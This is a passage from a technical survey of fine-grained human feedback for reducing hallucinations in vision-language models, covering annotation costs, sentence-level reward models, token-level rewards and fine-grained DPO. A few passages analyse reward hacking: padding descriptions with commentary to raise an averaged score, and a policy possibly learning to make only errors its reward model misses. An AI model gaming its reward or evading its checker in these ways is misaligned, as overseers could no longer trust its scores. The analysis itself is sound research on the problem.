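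Corrections also miss part of $Y_p$. Yu and colleagues define it to include helpfulness as well as trustworthiness, but they ask annotators to change only what is false. The corrected kitchen description keeps the original's level of detail, order and emphasis, so training on the pair cannot teach a model whether the hooks were worth mentioning or whether the woman should have come first. Corrections also don't record how serious an error is. An invented cat and a miscounted mug are each one corrected segment, though a reader would probably mind the cat more.

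Although a comparison mixes everything into one answer, it can capture all of this, which is one reason people still use comparisons to evaluate models. For *CapArena* (2025), annotators made more than 6,000 comparisons of whole detailed descriptions, a task with no single right answer.

Sentence-level ratings apply to one text at a time, which avoids differences in wording between two texts. But a reward model could still predict many of the ratings correctly from a sentence's position, without using the image, because the first sentence is rarely wrong.

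### Published prices and times

The clearest price is for comparisons. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 of them, or $0.30 each. Each comparison covers two responses, so they paid $0.15 per response read. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, $0.30 pays for 72 seconds of work.

Yan and colleagues don't report what their sentence-level ratings cost, but they say that 15 annotators needed about three weeks for 15,440 descriptions. If all 15 worked on this full-time, at 40 hours a week, they spent about 1,800 hours, or 7 minutes per description. The real time was lower if some of them worked part-time. The 7 minutes also include the annotators' other tasks, such as listing what each description left out. More complex photographs would presumably have taken longer.

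At $15 an hour, 7 minutes of annotation costs $1.75, and the whole data set would have cost up to $27,000, nine times what Sun and colleagues spent. Professional annotators may well earn more than $15 an hour.

Mickus and colleagues report the hourly wage they paid for segment labels, but not the hours worked or the total cost. They paid about €15 an hour to annotators, mostly university students in Europe, who marked wrong passages in answers from the five models and in the human-written answers. Each annotator handled about 1,250 answers over a month, at their own pace, and three annotators judged each answer. At €15 an hour, each minute of an annotator's time cost €0.25, so an answer would cost €1.50 if all three annotators spent two minutes on it.

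Corrections are the most informative kind of feedback, and their cost is the least clear. Yu and colleagues describe how they collected them but not what they paid or how long the work took. We can still calculate how expensive corrections would have to be to cancel out the saving from needing fewer of them. Sun and colleagues spent $3,000 on comparisons. Yu and colleagues would have spent the same on their roughly 1,400 corrected responses at $2.14 each, which pays for about 8.6 minutes of work at $15 an hour. With 2.65 corrected segments per response, that is a little over three minutes per segment, including the time to read the true statements around it. Fixing a colour takes less time than that, but reading a blurred clock might take more.

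| Type of feedback | Published figures | Per description | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (Sun and colleagues) | $3,000 for 10,000 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Sentence-level rating (Yan and colleagues) | 15 people, about three weeks, 15,440 descriptions | At most about 7 minutes | Roughly 1 minute at most |
| Segment label (Mickus and colleagues) | About €15 an hour, three judgements per answer | Hours not given | Hours not given |
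| Correction (Yu and colleagues) | None | Not given | Not given |

The figure of one minute per sentence is based on an assumed length of about seven sentences per description, the average for LLaVA-NeXT in HalDec-Bench. Yan and colleagues used descriptions from the older LLaVA model, whose average may differ.

Yan and colleagues consider ratings much cheaper than having people write good descriptions from scratch, which seems likely, although they give no figures for either. The cost of corrections should fall in between, because the annotator rewrites only the parts that were wrong. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes the cost of collecting enough human labels for individual tokens as prohibitive, but annotators can mark a whole segment, which labels every token in it. The main cost is checking the text against the image. At 7 minutes and $1.75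 per description, 100,000 descriptions would cost $175,000, which is far too much for most university groups but not for a large AI company.

### The cost of an extra label

Part of that checking is necessary whatever the annotator records. *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), which is about people describing images, splits the time for an annotation into two parts:

$$T=T_{\text{in}}+T_{\text{out}},$$

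where $T_{\text{in}}$ is the time spent observing the image and $T_{\text{out}}$ the time spent producing the annotation. If several people annotate the same image separately, each of them has to spend $T_{\text{in}}$ again. One person who gives several labels spends it only once.

This helps explain why sentence-level ratings need not take several times as long as an overall rating. To choose fairly between two descriptions, an annotator has to look for errors in both, but then records only the choice. In an invented example, an annotator needs 20 seconds to look over the kitchen photograph, 8 seconds to check each sentence and 2 seconds to record each answer. Rating all six sentences takes 80 seconds. Comparing the description with another of the same length takes 118 seconds if the annotator checks both in full.

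In practice, annotators who compare two descriptions may stop as soon as one looks worse. Someone who checked only the first three sentences of each would need 70 seconds and would never reach the part about the cat. Sentence-level ratings require an answer for every sentence, which makes skipping harder. Some of the extra time they take may therefore go to more careful checking.

Collins and colleagues measured how long people take to compare generated images. People saw two images and chose the better one, either overall or on a single attribute, and could also say they were unsure. The overall choice took 52.7 seconds on average. Choices on single attributes took between 12.8 seconds (which image was funnier) and 56.1 seconds (distortion). All eight attributes together took 186 seconds, 3.5 times as long as the overall choice, but the average attribute took less than half as long.

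Some of those answers were almost useless. Annotators answered "unsure" 98.6% of the time when asked which image was funnier, 83.2% when asked which was more disturbing, and 49.5% when asked for an overall choice. A quick question is of little use if people can hardly ever answer it, and Collins and colleagues warn against collecting more detailed feedback blindly. Their timings do not carry over directly to descriptions, because judging an image's brightness doesn't involve checking text. Wu and colleagues timed both part-by-part feedback and comparisons for long text answers.

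### Information per minute

Part-by-part feedback looks less impressive when measured in bits per minute. At one minute per sentence, ratings of ShareGPT's descriptions convey about 0.84 bits per minute, and ratings of GPT-5's convey 0.35. A comparison that takes 72 seconds and conveys a full bit works out to 0.83. On these figures, the two methods are about equal for the older model, and comparisons convey more per minute for the newer one.

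These numbers are all too uncertain to settle the matter. One minute per sentence is an upper limit that includes other tasks, and at 20 seconds per sentence, ratings would yield three times as much information per minute. The time for comparisons is probably too short for long descriptions. Two ShareGPT descriptions contain about 320 words, which take 80 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, before any checking. Few comparisons provide a full bit of information about accuracy, because annotators make mistakes and each choice partly reflects style.

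The estimate shows that counting labels per description exaggerates the advantage of finer feedback. Only experiments that give both methods the same budget can show which produces the better model.

### The cost of finding an error

A developer who wants to remove hallucinations may care more about the cost per error found than the cost per label. The cost per error cannot be calculated for comparisons, because they do not locate errors.

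With sentence-level ratings, the cost of finding an error depends mainly on how often the model is wrong. At one minute per sentence and $15 an hour, annotators would need about 5 minutes ($1.31) to find a wrong sentence by LLaVA-NeXT and about 15 minutes ($3.85) to find one by GPT-5. The true gap is probably wider, because checking for subtler errors takes longer.

A developer who improves a model may also have to pay for new labels, because labels for the old model may not suit the new one. Each error costs more to find in the improved model than in the old one.

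Mickus and colleagues found that most annotations of randomly chosen answers contained no marks. To get more errors from the same number of labels, they had a model, Gemma 3, pick out answers that seemed likely to contain errors, and annotators did mark more passages in these. But Gemma 3 raised many false alarms and, in the random sample, missed many errors that annotators found. Selecting answers this way favours errors that a model can already recognise, which may not be the ones that most need human attention.

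People also wrote wrong answers deliberately, putting a single type of error into each, so rare types such as miscounting could be collected in any quantity. Annotators agreed more often about these answers than about the models' own. The written answers were meant for testing error detectors, and they have the further advantage of not becoming outdated when a particular model does. They would be less suitable as training data, because people may invent mistakes that the model being trained doesn't make.

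## Reward models trained on sentence ratings

A reward model trained on annotators' ratings can score descriptions that no annotator has read, so a few thousand rated texts can guide training on any number of others. How much this helps depends on how often the scores are right, including for text from models whose output nobody has rated.

### A classifier at the end of each sentence

Gunjal and colleagues built their reward model from InstructBLIP, which had also generated the descriptions in M-HalDetect. A language model normally ends in a layer that converts the vector at each token into probabilities for the next token. They replaced this layer with a classifier, which converts the vector into probabilities for the labels "accurate", "inaccurate" and, in some versions, "analysis".

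The classifier could give a label at every token, but training uses only the label at the last token of each sentence and masks (ignores) the others. In the kitchen description, six positions count, one at each full stop. The model processes text from left to right, so the vector at the fifth full stop depends on the image and the first five sentences, but not on the sixth. The whole claim about the cat is available at that point, as it would not be at the word "black". Training minimises the cross-entropy

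$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_j(c_j),$$

where $m$ is the number of sentences, $c_j$ is the annotators' label for sentence $j$, and $p_j(c_j)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. If it gives "inaccurate" a probability of 20% for the cat sentence, that sentence adds 1.61 to the sum. At 90% it adds only 0.11. The pairwise loss for overall ratings depends only on the gap between two scores, but here every sentence has a right answer of its own.

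Gunjal and colleagues trained on 12,800 descriptions and tested on 3,200 descriptions of other images. They also trained versions that classify segments instead of sentences, using the last token of each segment. The accuracies were:

| Unit | Two classes (accurate, inaccurate) | Three classes (with analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Segments | 83.9% | 77.2% |

The sentence figure is less impressive than it looks, because if about 30% of the sentences were inaccurate, a classifier that called every sentence accurate would be right 70% of the time. The segment figure is an upper limit, because the researchers gave the model the annotators' own segment boundaries. Annotators usually start a new segment where the label changes, so a boundary in the middle of a sentence is a clue to the labels. New descriptions come without boundaries, so only the sentence version could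 score them.

More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped much. One version of the reward model reached 73.8% accuracy with a quarter of the training data, 74.7% with half and 74.9% with all of it. These figures don't match the accuracies the researchers report elsewhere for the same version, so only the trend is informative. How much of the model was retrained mattered more. When the researchers trained only the new classifier and left the rest of InstructBLIP unchanged, accuracy dropped by around 20%, but also training the last layer of the language model was enough to reach 78.4%.

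### From sentence scores to a score for the description

To choose between whole descriptions, Gunjal and colleagues needed one number for each. They averaged the logarithms of the sentence probabilities:

$$S=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log q_j,$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that sentence $j$ contains no hallucination. A perfect description scores 0, and higher scores are worse. Suppose the reward model gives the cat sentence a $q_j$ of 0.2 and the other five sentences 0.95 each. The kitchen description then scores 0.31. Without the cat sentence it would score 0.05.

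Because $S$ is an average, a model can also improve it by adding safe sentences. If the kitchen description ended with "The room has a warm and welcoming atmosphere" and that sentence got 0.99, the score would improve from 0.31 to 0.27 even with the cat still in the description. Adding up the logarithms instead of averaging them would remove this incentive, but the shortest description would then tend to score best, because every extra sentence carries some risk.

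The two-class reward model made the problem worse. It gave low scores to hallucinations, as intended, but very high scores to analysis, which it had learned to treat as accurate. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that harmless commentary is much easier to recognise than a true factual statement. A remark about the atmosphere looks like harmless commentary on almost any photograph, but "Three white mugs hang from hooks on the wall" is true only if the photograph shows them. Selecting responses by the two-class score therefore favoured those with more commentary and less description.

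They switched to the three-class model, which separates commentary from fact, and found the bias smaller. When they merged its "accurate" and "analysis" labels afterwards, it was about as accurate as the two-class model. They don't explain how the probability of "analysis" enters the score. If analysis still counts fully as free of hallucination, padding a response with commentary would still raise its score.

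### Choosing the best of 16 or 64 descriptions

The main test of the three-class reward model was best-of-n sampling on 50 COCO photographs outside M-HalDetect. People labelled the chosen descriptions under the same rules as before. The score was the share of non-analysis words that were not inaccurate, so commentary could not raise it directly.

| Model | Description | Reward model's score (lower is better) | Truthful content |
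|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Single | 0.97 | 71% |
| InstructBLIP | Best of 16 | 0.36 | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | Best of 64 | 0.26 | 87% |
| InstructBLIP | Worst of 64 | 1.76 | 53% |
| LLaVA | Single | 0.38 | 80.5% |
| LLaVA | Best of 16 | 0.16 | 83.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Single | 1.26 | 47.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Best of 16 | 0.60 | 70.7% |

With 64 samples, the hallucinated share of InstructBLIP's content fell by 55%, from 29% to 13%. The comparison is demanding because the single description came from InstructBLIP's most cautious setting, which always picks the most probable next token. The gap between the best and worst of the 64 shows that the same model's descriptions of a photograph can differ considerably, and that a reward model with 79% accuracy on sentences can tell the extremes apart.

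The first 16 samples added 11 percentage points of truthful content, and the next 48 added five. There is no sign of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found in text models, but choosing from 64 samples is not very strong selection. It is already too slow for most products, because the model has to write 64 descriptions to deliver one.

The scores also tracked human judgement across settings. For the twelve settings that Gunjal and colleagues evaluated, including InstructBLIP trained on the labels without a reward model, the correlation between the average score and the truthful share is about −0.91. Averaging over 50 images smooths out a lot of noise, so the correlation for single descriptions must be weaker. The researchers recommend the score for early comparisons between training settings, not as a replacement for human evaluation.

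### Descriptions by other models

The training data included nothing from LLaVA or mPLUG-Owl, two other open models from 2023. For mPLUG-Owl, choosing the best of 16 lowered the hallucinated share from 52.4% to 29.3%. That is a reduction of 44%, although the abstract gives 57%, as does the published version. The 57% may come from confusing the reduction with the proportion of hallucinated content that remained, which was 56%. Even a 44% reduction is a large effect for a reward model trained only on InstructBLIP's mistakes.

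For LLaVA the reduction was 15%, from 19.5% to 16.6%, which could easily be chance. If the truthful share had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across descriptions, each average over 50 images would have a standard error of 2.8 points, about as large as the gain. The reward model's score for LLaVA still improved by more than half, to 0.16. That was better than the score for InstructBLIP's best of 64, yet people found less truthful content in LLaVA's descriptions (83.4% against 87%). The same score evidently doesn't correspond to the same level of truthfulness in every model. The reward model may have failed to detect errors that LLaVA makes and InstructBLIP does not.

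### A reward model that answers in words

Yan and colleagues kept the language model's ordinary output layer and trained their reward model to generate its assessment as text. The reward model starts from the same version of LLaVA that generated the rated descriptions. For each sentence, it receives the image, the description up to and including that sentence, and a request to assess the sentence's accuracy. The answer is either positive or one of the error types that annotators had recorded. For the fifth sentence of the kitchen description, the text would be sentences 1 to 5, and the correct answer would be that the fifth sentence mentions an object that isn't in the image.

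In both designs, including Gunjal and colleagues' classifier, the reward model has access to the text before a sentence but not after it. The written verdict requires a separate run for each sentence, six in the kitchen example, while the classifier needs only one run in total. But the written verdict can use the error types without a separate classifier for each, and producing it is similar to what LLaVA already does, answering questions about images.

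ViGoR also scores descriptions with an object detector called Grounding DINO. Software extracts the nouns from a description, and the detector searches the image for each of them. It gives a positive score for each object it finds and a penalty for each one it doesn't. This can detect that a description mentions a cat that isn't in the image, but not whether an apron is green or a kettle is behind a woman. The detector also can't check much about regions without clear edges, such as sky or grass. Yan and colleagues kept the human ratings partly because of these limits.

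The training loop has five steps:

1. LLaVA writes five descriptions of each of 25,574 photographs from ADE20K.
2. The reward model rates every sentence, and the detector checks every noun.
3. A program rescales the penalties from the two sources according to how much each varies, and adds them up. It keeps the description with the smallest total, using positive scores only to break ties.
4. The program deletes every sentence of that description that names an absent object.
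5. LLaVA trains on the remaining text by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as if a person had written it.

The fourth step deletes sentences with errors that survive the selection. All five samples may contain errors, and even the best may mention a cat on the windowsill. Deleting that sentence also deletes the true statement that there is a windowsill, and nothing replaces it. The fine-tuned model therefore learns to leave out the cat but not to describe the fern.

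All five samples came from the original LLaVA, before this fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues expected new samples taken as the model improved to work better, but this would have needed far more computing. The fine-tuning itself took seven hours on eight GPUs.

### ViGoR's results

To test the descriptions, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rank four versions of LLaVA on 300 COCO photographs. It ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 on seven criteria, including hallucinations, counting, attributes and level of detail. These were the average ranks:

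| Version | Average over seven criteria | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings and detector | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Detector only | 2.24 | 2.06 |
| Human ratings only | 2.55 | 2.96 |
| Original LLaVA (implied by the other ranks) | 3.24 | 3.01 |

The version trained with only a free, off-the-shelf detector did better than the one trained with only human feedback, which 15 annotators provided over three weeks. The version trained with both did best. One possible reason for the detector's advantage is that the reward model learned from simple COCO photographs but scored descriptions of complex ADE20K scenes, while the detector was built for varied images. The human-feedback version did worst on detail, where it ranked barely above the original model.

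These ranks can't show what kind of error each source fixed. Within each version, the ranks for hallucinations, counting, attributes and relationships differ by at most 0.03. The detector-only version ranks as well on attributes as on hallucinations, although the detector cannot check attributes. GPT-4V probably judged each description as a whole and ranked it nearly the same in every category. Ranks also don't measure how many errors remain, because one of the four descriptions ranks first even if all four are poor.

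Tests with short answers give firmer numbers. POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The original LLaVA was right on 51–54% of them, depending on how the absent objects were chosen, barely better than guessing. After ViGoR training it was right on 76–85%. On MME, which also tests counting, colour, position and reading, the total rose from 960 to 1,309. A version with a reward model that gave one verdict per description reached 1,027. On MMHal-Bench the score went from 1.3 to 1.6. ViGoR trained LLaVA only to write descriptions, so these gains suggest it made the model use the image more in general. The gains combine the effects of the ratings, the detector and the deletions.

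### Rewards inside the text

Best-of-n sampling and ViGoR both reduce the sentence ratings to a choice between whole descriptions. Reinforcement learning can instead apply each rating to the part of the description it rates. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) does this with three reward models, one each for invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relationships. These models classify at the last token of each sub-sentence, much like Gunjal and colleagues' classifier.

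Their labels came from AI models rather than people. ChatGPT split each sub-sentence into simple facts, and LLaVA-1.5 checked every fact against the image. The sentence about the cat would become "There is a cat", "There is a windowsill", "The cat is black" and "The cat is sleeping on the windowsill". Jing and Du used 3,500 examples to train the reward models and 14,000 to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA.

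During reinforcement learning, only the last token of each sub-sentence earns a reward. For sub-sentence $i$ it is

$$R_i=-\left(w_{\text{obj}}\,e_i^{\text{obj}}+w_{\text{att}}\,e_i^{\text{att}}+w_{\text{rel}}\,e_i^{\text{rel}}\right).$$

Here $e_i^{\text{obj}}$, $e_i^{\text{att}}$ and $e_i^{\text{rel}}$ are the outputs of the reward models for objects, attributes and relationships, and each $w$ is the weight of that type of error.

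If each sentence in the kitchen description counts as one sub-sentence, all weights are 1, and each reward model returns 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the reward at the fifth full stop is −3, because three claims about the cat are false, one of each type. The reward is 0 at every other token. If the description had given the apron the wrong colour, the reward at the second full stop would have been −1. An invented object can thus lower the reward more than a wrong detail, because an object that doesn't exist has no true attributes or relationships either.

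The model receives the penalty at the end of the sentence, but the mistake came earlier, at the word "cat". Jing and Du used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to pass the penalty back to earlier words. PPO trains a second network to predict the total reward still to come. Suppose its prediction falls from −0.3 after the fourth sentence to −2.8 after "A black cat". The drop indicates where the mistake is, and training lowers the probability of those words most. When the network predicts poorly, part of the penalty also reaches the true sentences before the cat. The later sentence about daylight is unaffected because no penalty comes after it. With a single reward at the end of the text, that sentence would have been penalized too.

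The most informative comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Before | One reward model for whole responses | FGAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned objects that are not in the image | 4.8% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Descriptions with at least one such object | 7.0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| POPE (F1) | 81.0 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 67% | 60% | 36% |

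Jing and Du also compare FGAIF with the original LLaVA. Of the objects that LLaVA mentioned, 9.1% were absent from the image. Most of the difference between the two models existed before the fine-grained rewards were used.

The first two rows probably concern single-sentence captions, not long descriptions. Jing and Du give an average length of 60.2 without a unit, and the two captions they print are 55 and 68 characters long. Such captions mention few objects, so credit assignment can make little difference. The drop from 67% to 36% on MMHal-Bench is much larger, but GPT-4 graded that test from text alone. MiniGPT-4, an older model with worse results on the other three measures, had an even lower rate of 24%. The best evidence for long texts is the description part of LLaVA-Bench, where FGAIF scored 93.6 and LLaVA-RLHF of the same size scored 79.0, again with GPT-4 as the grader.

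Removing the object reward model increased the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench the most, from 36% to 56%. The rate rose to 45% without the attribute model and to 44% without the relationship model.

### Keeping the penalty in its place

Newer methods no longer rely on a second network to find the mistake. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, give each sub-sentence a reward of its own and apply it to all the tokens in that sub-sentence and to no others. For sub-sentence $j$ the reward is

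$$r_j=\begin{cases}-r_h\,\lambda_h(n_j^{\text{hal}}) & \text{if it names an absent object,}\\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if it names no listed object,}\\ r_g\,\lambda_g(n_j^{\text{new}})+r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n_j^{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$n_j^{\text{hal}}$, $n_j^{\text{new}}$ and $n_j^{\text{rep}}$ count the absent objects, the real objects mentioned for the first time and the real objects mentioned again. The constants $r_h$, $r_{\text{reg}}$, $r_g$ and $r_{\text{rep}}$ set the sizes of the penalties and rewards, and the functions $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_g$ increase with the counts. The sentence "A black cat sleeps on the windowsill" gets a penalty, and mentioning a real windowsill doesn't reduce it. The sentence about the kettle and the stove earns a reward. A remark about the welcoming atmosphere gets a small penalty because it names no objects. This penalty counters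 the padding that Gunjal and colleagues' first reward model had encouraged.

This method has no reward model. Long and colleagues listed 160 kinds of object and had Qwen3.6-27B, an open vision-language model, record which were present and which were absent in each of 5,000 photographs. During training, a program determines the rewards by looking up each object in the list. With these rewards, the share of objects mentioned by Qwen2.5-VL-7B that were not in the image fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, while coverage of the listed objects rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. Three methods that used the same lists but gave each description one shared reward scored below the untrained model on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage.

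Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, go down to the level of words. Their reward model, Perceval, writes out its checks and then copies the exact wrong passages from the text, so it resembles ViGoR's written verdicts but locates the error more closely. It works within GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to one question and each answer gets an "advantage" $\hat{A}$, which is positive if the answer earned more reward than the group's average. Perceval adjusts the advantage at each token:

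$$\hat{A}'_t=\hat{A}-\alpha\,m_t\,|\hat{A}|,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in a wrong passage and 0 for the rest.

Min and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha=0.1$. If the kitchen description had an advantage of 1, the words about the cat would get 0.9, so training would still make them more likely, but slightly less than the other words. A stronger setting of 0.3 gave worse results than leaving Perceval out. The researchers attribute this to harmless words, such as articles, inside the marked passages. On V*, a test of finding small objects in large photographs, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 80.1% to 83.3%, or six more correct answers out of 191.

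To check for reward hacking, Min and colleagues tracked the share of answers in which Perceval found a hallucination. This share fell and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the model had not learned to deceive Perceval. But the curve could look the same if the model had learned to make only errors that Perceval misses. Ruling that out would require human labels for answers from late in training.

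### Whether ratings of one model hold for the next

Old ratings may not suit a new model that makes different kinds of errors. Even if the new model makes the same kinds of errors less often, it needs a more accurate reward model, because otherwise a larger share of the sentences flagged as false will be true. Suppose a reward model correctly classifies 79% of true sentences and 79% of false ones. At ShareGPT's error rate in HalDec-Bench (26.6% of sentences), 58% of the sentences it flags would be false. At GPT-5's rate (6.5%), only 21% would be, so training would mostly penalize true sentences.

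The best recent evidence on different kinds of error is more encouraging. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected about 92,000 of six models' answers to questions about images. Two larger models labelled every word, and people reviewed the answers on which those two disagreed. The researchers trained a detector on labelled answers from five of the six models and tested it on answers from all six.

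The detector, a version of Qwen3.8-27B, reached an average F1 of 70.1 on the five models whose answers it was trained on and 64.5 on a sixth, Qwen3.5-4B, whose answers it was not trained on. The sixth model's errors were already harder to find before the detector was trained on the labels, when it scored 57.6 on the five and 52.4 on the sixth. Training added about 12 points in both cases, so almost all of the benefit carried over to the sixth model.

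This is one held-out model of about the same size as most of the others, answering the same kinds of question. The answers average only nine words, so they give little indication of how well a detector would work on the later sentences of a long description. Labels from a much older model may be less useful. Shi and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the internal vectors of LLaVA-1.5 and applied it to newer models by mapping their vectors onto LLaVA's. Compared with a similar classifier trained on each model's own labels, its F1 was two to three points lower on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2, six points lower on InternVL3.5, and twelve points lower on GLM-4.6V. Part of that loss may come from the mapping and not from the labels. A reward model that takes the image and the text as input, like Gunjal and colleagues', doesn't need a mapping.

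As reinforcement learning changes what a model writes, the reward model also has to score text that is less and less like its training data. Gunjal and colleagues did only one round of collecting labels and training, and they note that developers usually repeat the cycle, which means paying for new labels each time.

Long and colleagues' lists avoid part of this expense because they describe photographs rather than sentences. A list recording that a kitchen has a fern and no cat stays correct whichever model describes the photograph. The vocabulary can still go out of date, since the researchers chose its 160 objects from those their own model tended to mention. The lists also don't record whether the apron is green or whether the woman is slicing or peeling the carrots, which an annotator reading the sentence would have checked.

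## Training directly on marked or corrected passages

In 2023 two teams changed the DPO loss to train vision-language models directly on annotators' labels, without first training a reward model. Gunjal and colleagues used marked segments, and Yu and colleagues used corrections.

Both teams wanted training to target the incorrect words in an output, which are usually few. For *DEEPO* (2026), two annotators marked the unsupported words in 600 failed outputs. They marked 6.4% of the tokens in answers about images and 7.1% in answers about videos. A penalty spread evenly over such an output falls mostly on correct words.

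### Pushing segments up or down

Gunjal and colleagues' method, fine-grained DPO, needs no pair of texts. Training goes through one description segment by segment. It makes accurate segments more likely and inaccurate ones less likely, and ignores the rest. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta k)\right],\qquad k=\begin{cases}r & \text{if the segment is accurate,}\\ -r & \text{if it is inaccurate,}\end{cases}\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

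Here $y$ is the segment, and $x$ is the image, the prompt and the text before the segment. As in plain DPO, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its frozen copy. Gunjal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. Because the segments don't overlap, a single pass through the description gives all their probabilities.

The kitchen description contains an accurate segment, "a steel kettle sits on the stove", and an inaccurate one, "A black cat sleeps". Suppose the frozen model gives each a probability of 1% in context. At the start of training, $r$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for both. Later in training, the kettle segment has risen to 2% and the cat segment has dropped to 0.25%. For the kettle, $r=\log 2\approx 0.69$, so $\beta k\approx 0.35$ and the loss is 0.53. For the cat, $r=\log 0.25\approx -1.39$. Because the segment is inaccurate, the sign is flipped, so $k\approx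 1.39$ and the loss is 0.41. If the cat segment had instead risen to 2%, its loss would be 0.88.

The push on a segment weakens as its probability moves in the right direction. Once the cat segment is a hundred times less likely than at the start, the push is less than a fifth as strong. This keeps errors that the model has already stopped making from dominating training.

In plain DPO, the term $Z(x)$ cancels because both texts in a pair answer the same prompt. With only one text it doesn't cancel, so fine-grained DPO leaves it out and compares each segment's score with zero. The proof that DPO reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning therefore doesn't carry over, and the support for fine-grained DPO is empirical.

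### Results on InstructBLIP

Gunjal and colleagues trained InstructBLIP on M-HalDetect, changing only the layers that connect the image to the language model and the final output layer. People then labelled its descriptions of 50 new photographs. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable next token, and at temperature 1 it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The share of truthful content, leaving out analysis, was:

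| Training | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | Not given |
| Analysis ignored | 83% | 75% |
| Analysis penalised | 70% | 58% |

With analysis ignored, the hallucinated share fell from 29% to 17%, a reduction of 41%. That is about as good as using the reward model to choose the best of 16 descriptions (18%) and somewhat worse than choosing the best of 64 (13%), but the trained model writes only one description. Gunjal and colleagues expected best-of-n sampling to do better because it can select from anything the model might write, while fine-grained DPO learns only from the descriptions in its training data.

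Penalising analysis as if it were inaccurate removed the whole benefit. The researchers suspect this is because InstructBLIP often stops right after its closing comment on the scene, so training that makes the comment less likely also makes the model less likely to stop. It keeps writing after running out of accurate things to describe, and the extra sentences contain more hallucinations. When describing the kitchen, it might skip the remark about a welcoming atmosphere and add a bowl of fruit that isn't there.

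This explanation is plausible, and comparing the lengths of the descriptions would be an easy way to test it. The 58% may look worse than it is, because there is no score for the untrained model at temperature 1, and random sampling would probably have lowered that model's score too.

The failure matters for writing annotation rules. Annotators had labeled commentary as a separate class, so the researchers could try both treatments on the same labels. If the rules had told annotators to mark commentary as wrong, the researchers could have gotten only the bad result.

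Gunjal and colleagues also noticed that the trained model's descriptions were slightly more generic and perhaps less precise. They took this as a hint that the model had overfitted to the training objective.

### Giving corrected words more weight

Yu and colleagues' corrections already form the pairs that plain DPO needs. But plain DPO adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each text with equal weight. Yu and colleagues replaced this sum with a weighted average and called the result dense DPO:

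$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|.$$

The tokens in unchanged segments are $y_u$, those in corrected segments are $y_c$, and $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. The weight $\gamma$ was 5. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer responses from getting higher scores.

Suppose an annotator corrects 4 tokens in a 64-token response and leaves the other 60 unchanged. If all tokens have equal weight, the corrected tokens make up 4/64, or about 6%, of the total weight. If each corrected token has a weight of 5 and the others keep a weight of 1, the corrected tokens make up 20/80, or 25%.

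These percentages overstate the effect of the extra weight, because unchanged tokens largely cancel. Those before the first correction cancel completely, since both versions begin with the same text. If 40 of the 60 unchanged tokens come before the correction, only 24 tokens can affect the result. The 4 corrected tokens make up 17% of the total weight of those 24 when all are weighted equally, and 50% with the extra weight.

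Even the 20 later tokens mostly cancel, because "on the windowsill" is about as likely after "A potted fern stands" as after "A black cat sleeps". Most of the difference between the two texts therefore comes from the corrected words even in plain DPO, which may be why it did nearly as well on the same corrections. Dividing by $N$ slightly weakens the cancellation. If a correction changes the length of a segment, $N$ differs between the two versions, and even the shared opening leaves a small remainder.

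### RLHF-V's results on Muffin

Yu and colleagues created RLHF-V by applying dense DPO to Muffin, a vision-language model with a 13-billion-parameter language model. They first fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with short answers written by people. They then used dense DPO to train it on about 1,400 corrected responses, which took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

Annotators then marked the errors in responses to 50 requests for image descriptions and 96 questions from MMHal-Bench. The table gives the share of responses with at least one error of each type.

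| Type of error | Muffin | After visual questions only | After visual questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Position | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% |
| Number | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |
| Any | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination rate reported in the abstract is the relative fall in responses with an object error, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of responses with any error fell by 26%, but more than half still contained one.

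The corrections produced only half of the fall in responses with errors. Of 146 responses, 109 contained an error at the start, 95 after training on visual questions, which involved no human feedback on Muffin's output, and 81 after the corrections. The visual questions produced most of the fall in number errors, perhaps because many of them ask how many of something there are. All of the fall in object and position errors came from the corrections.

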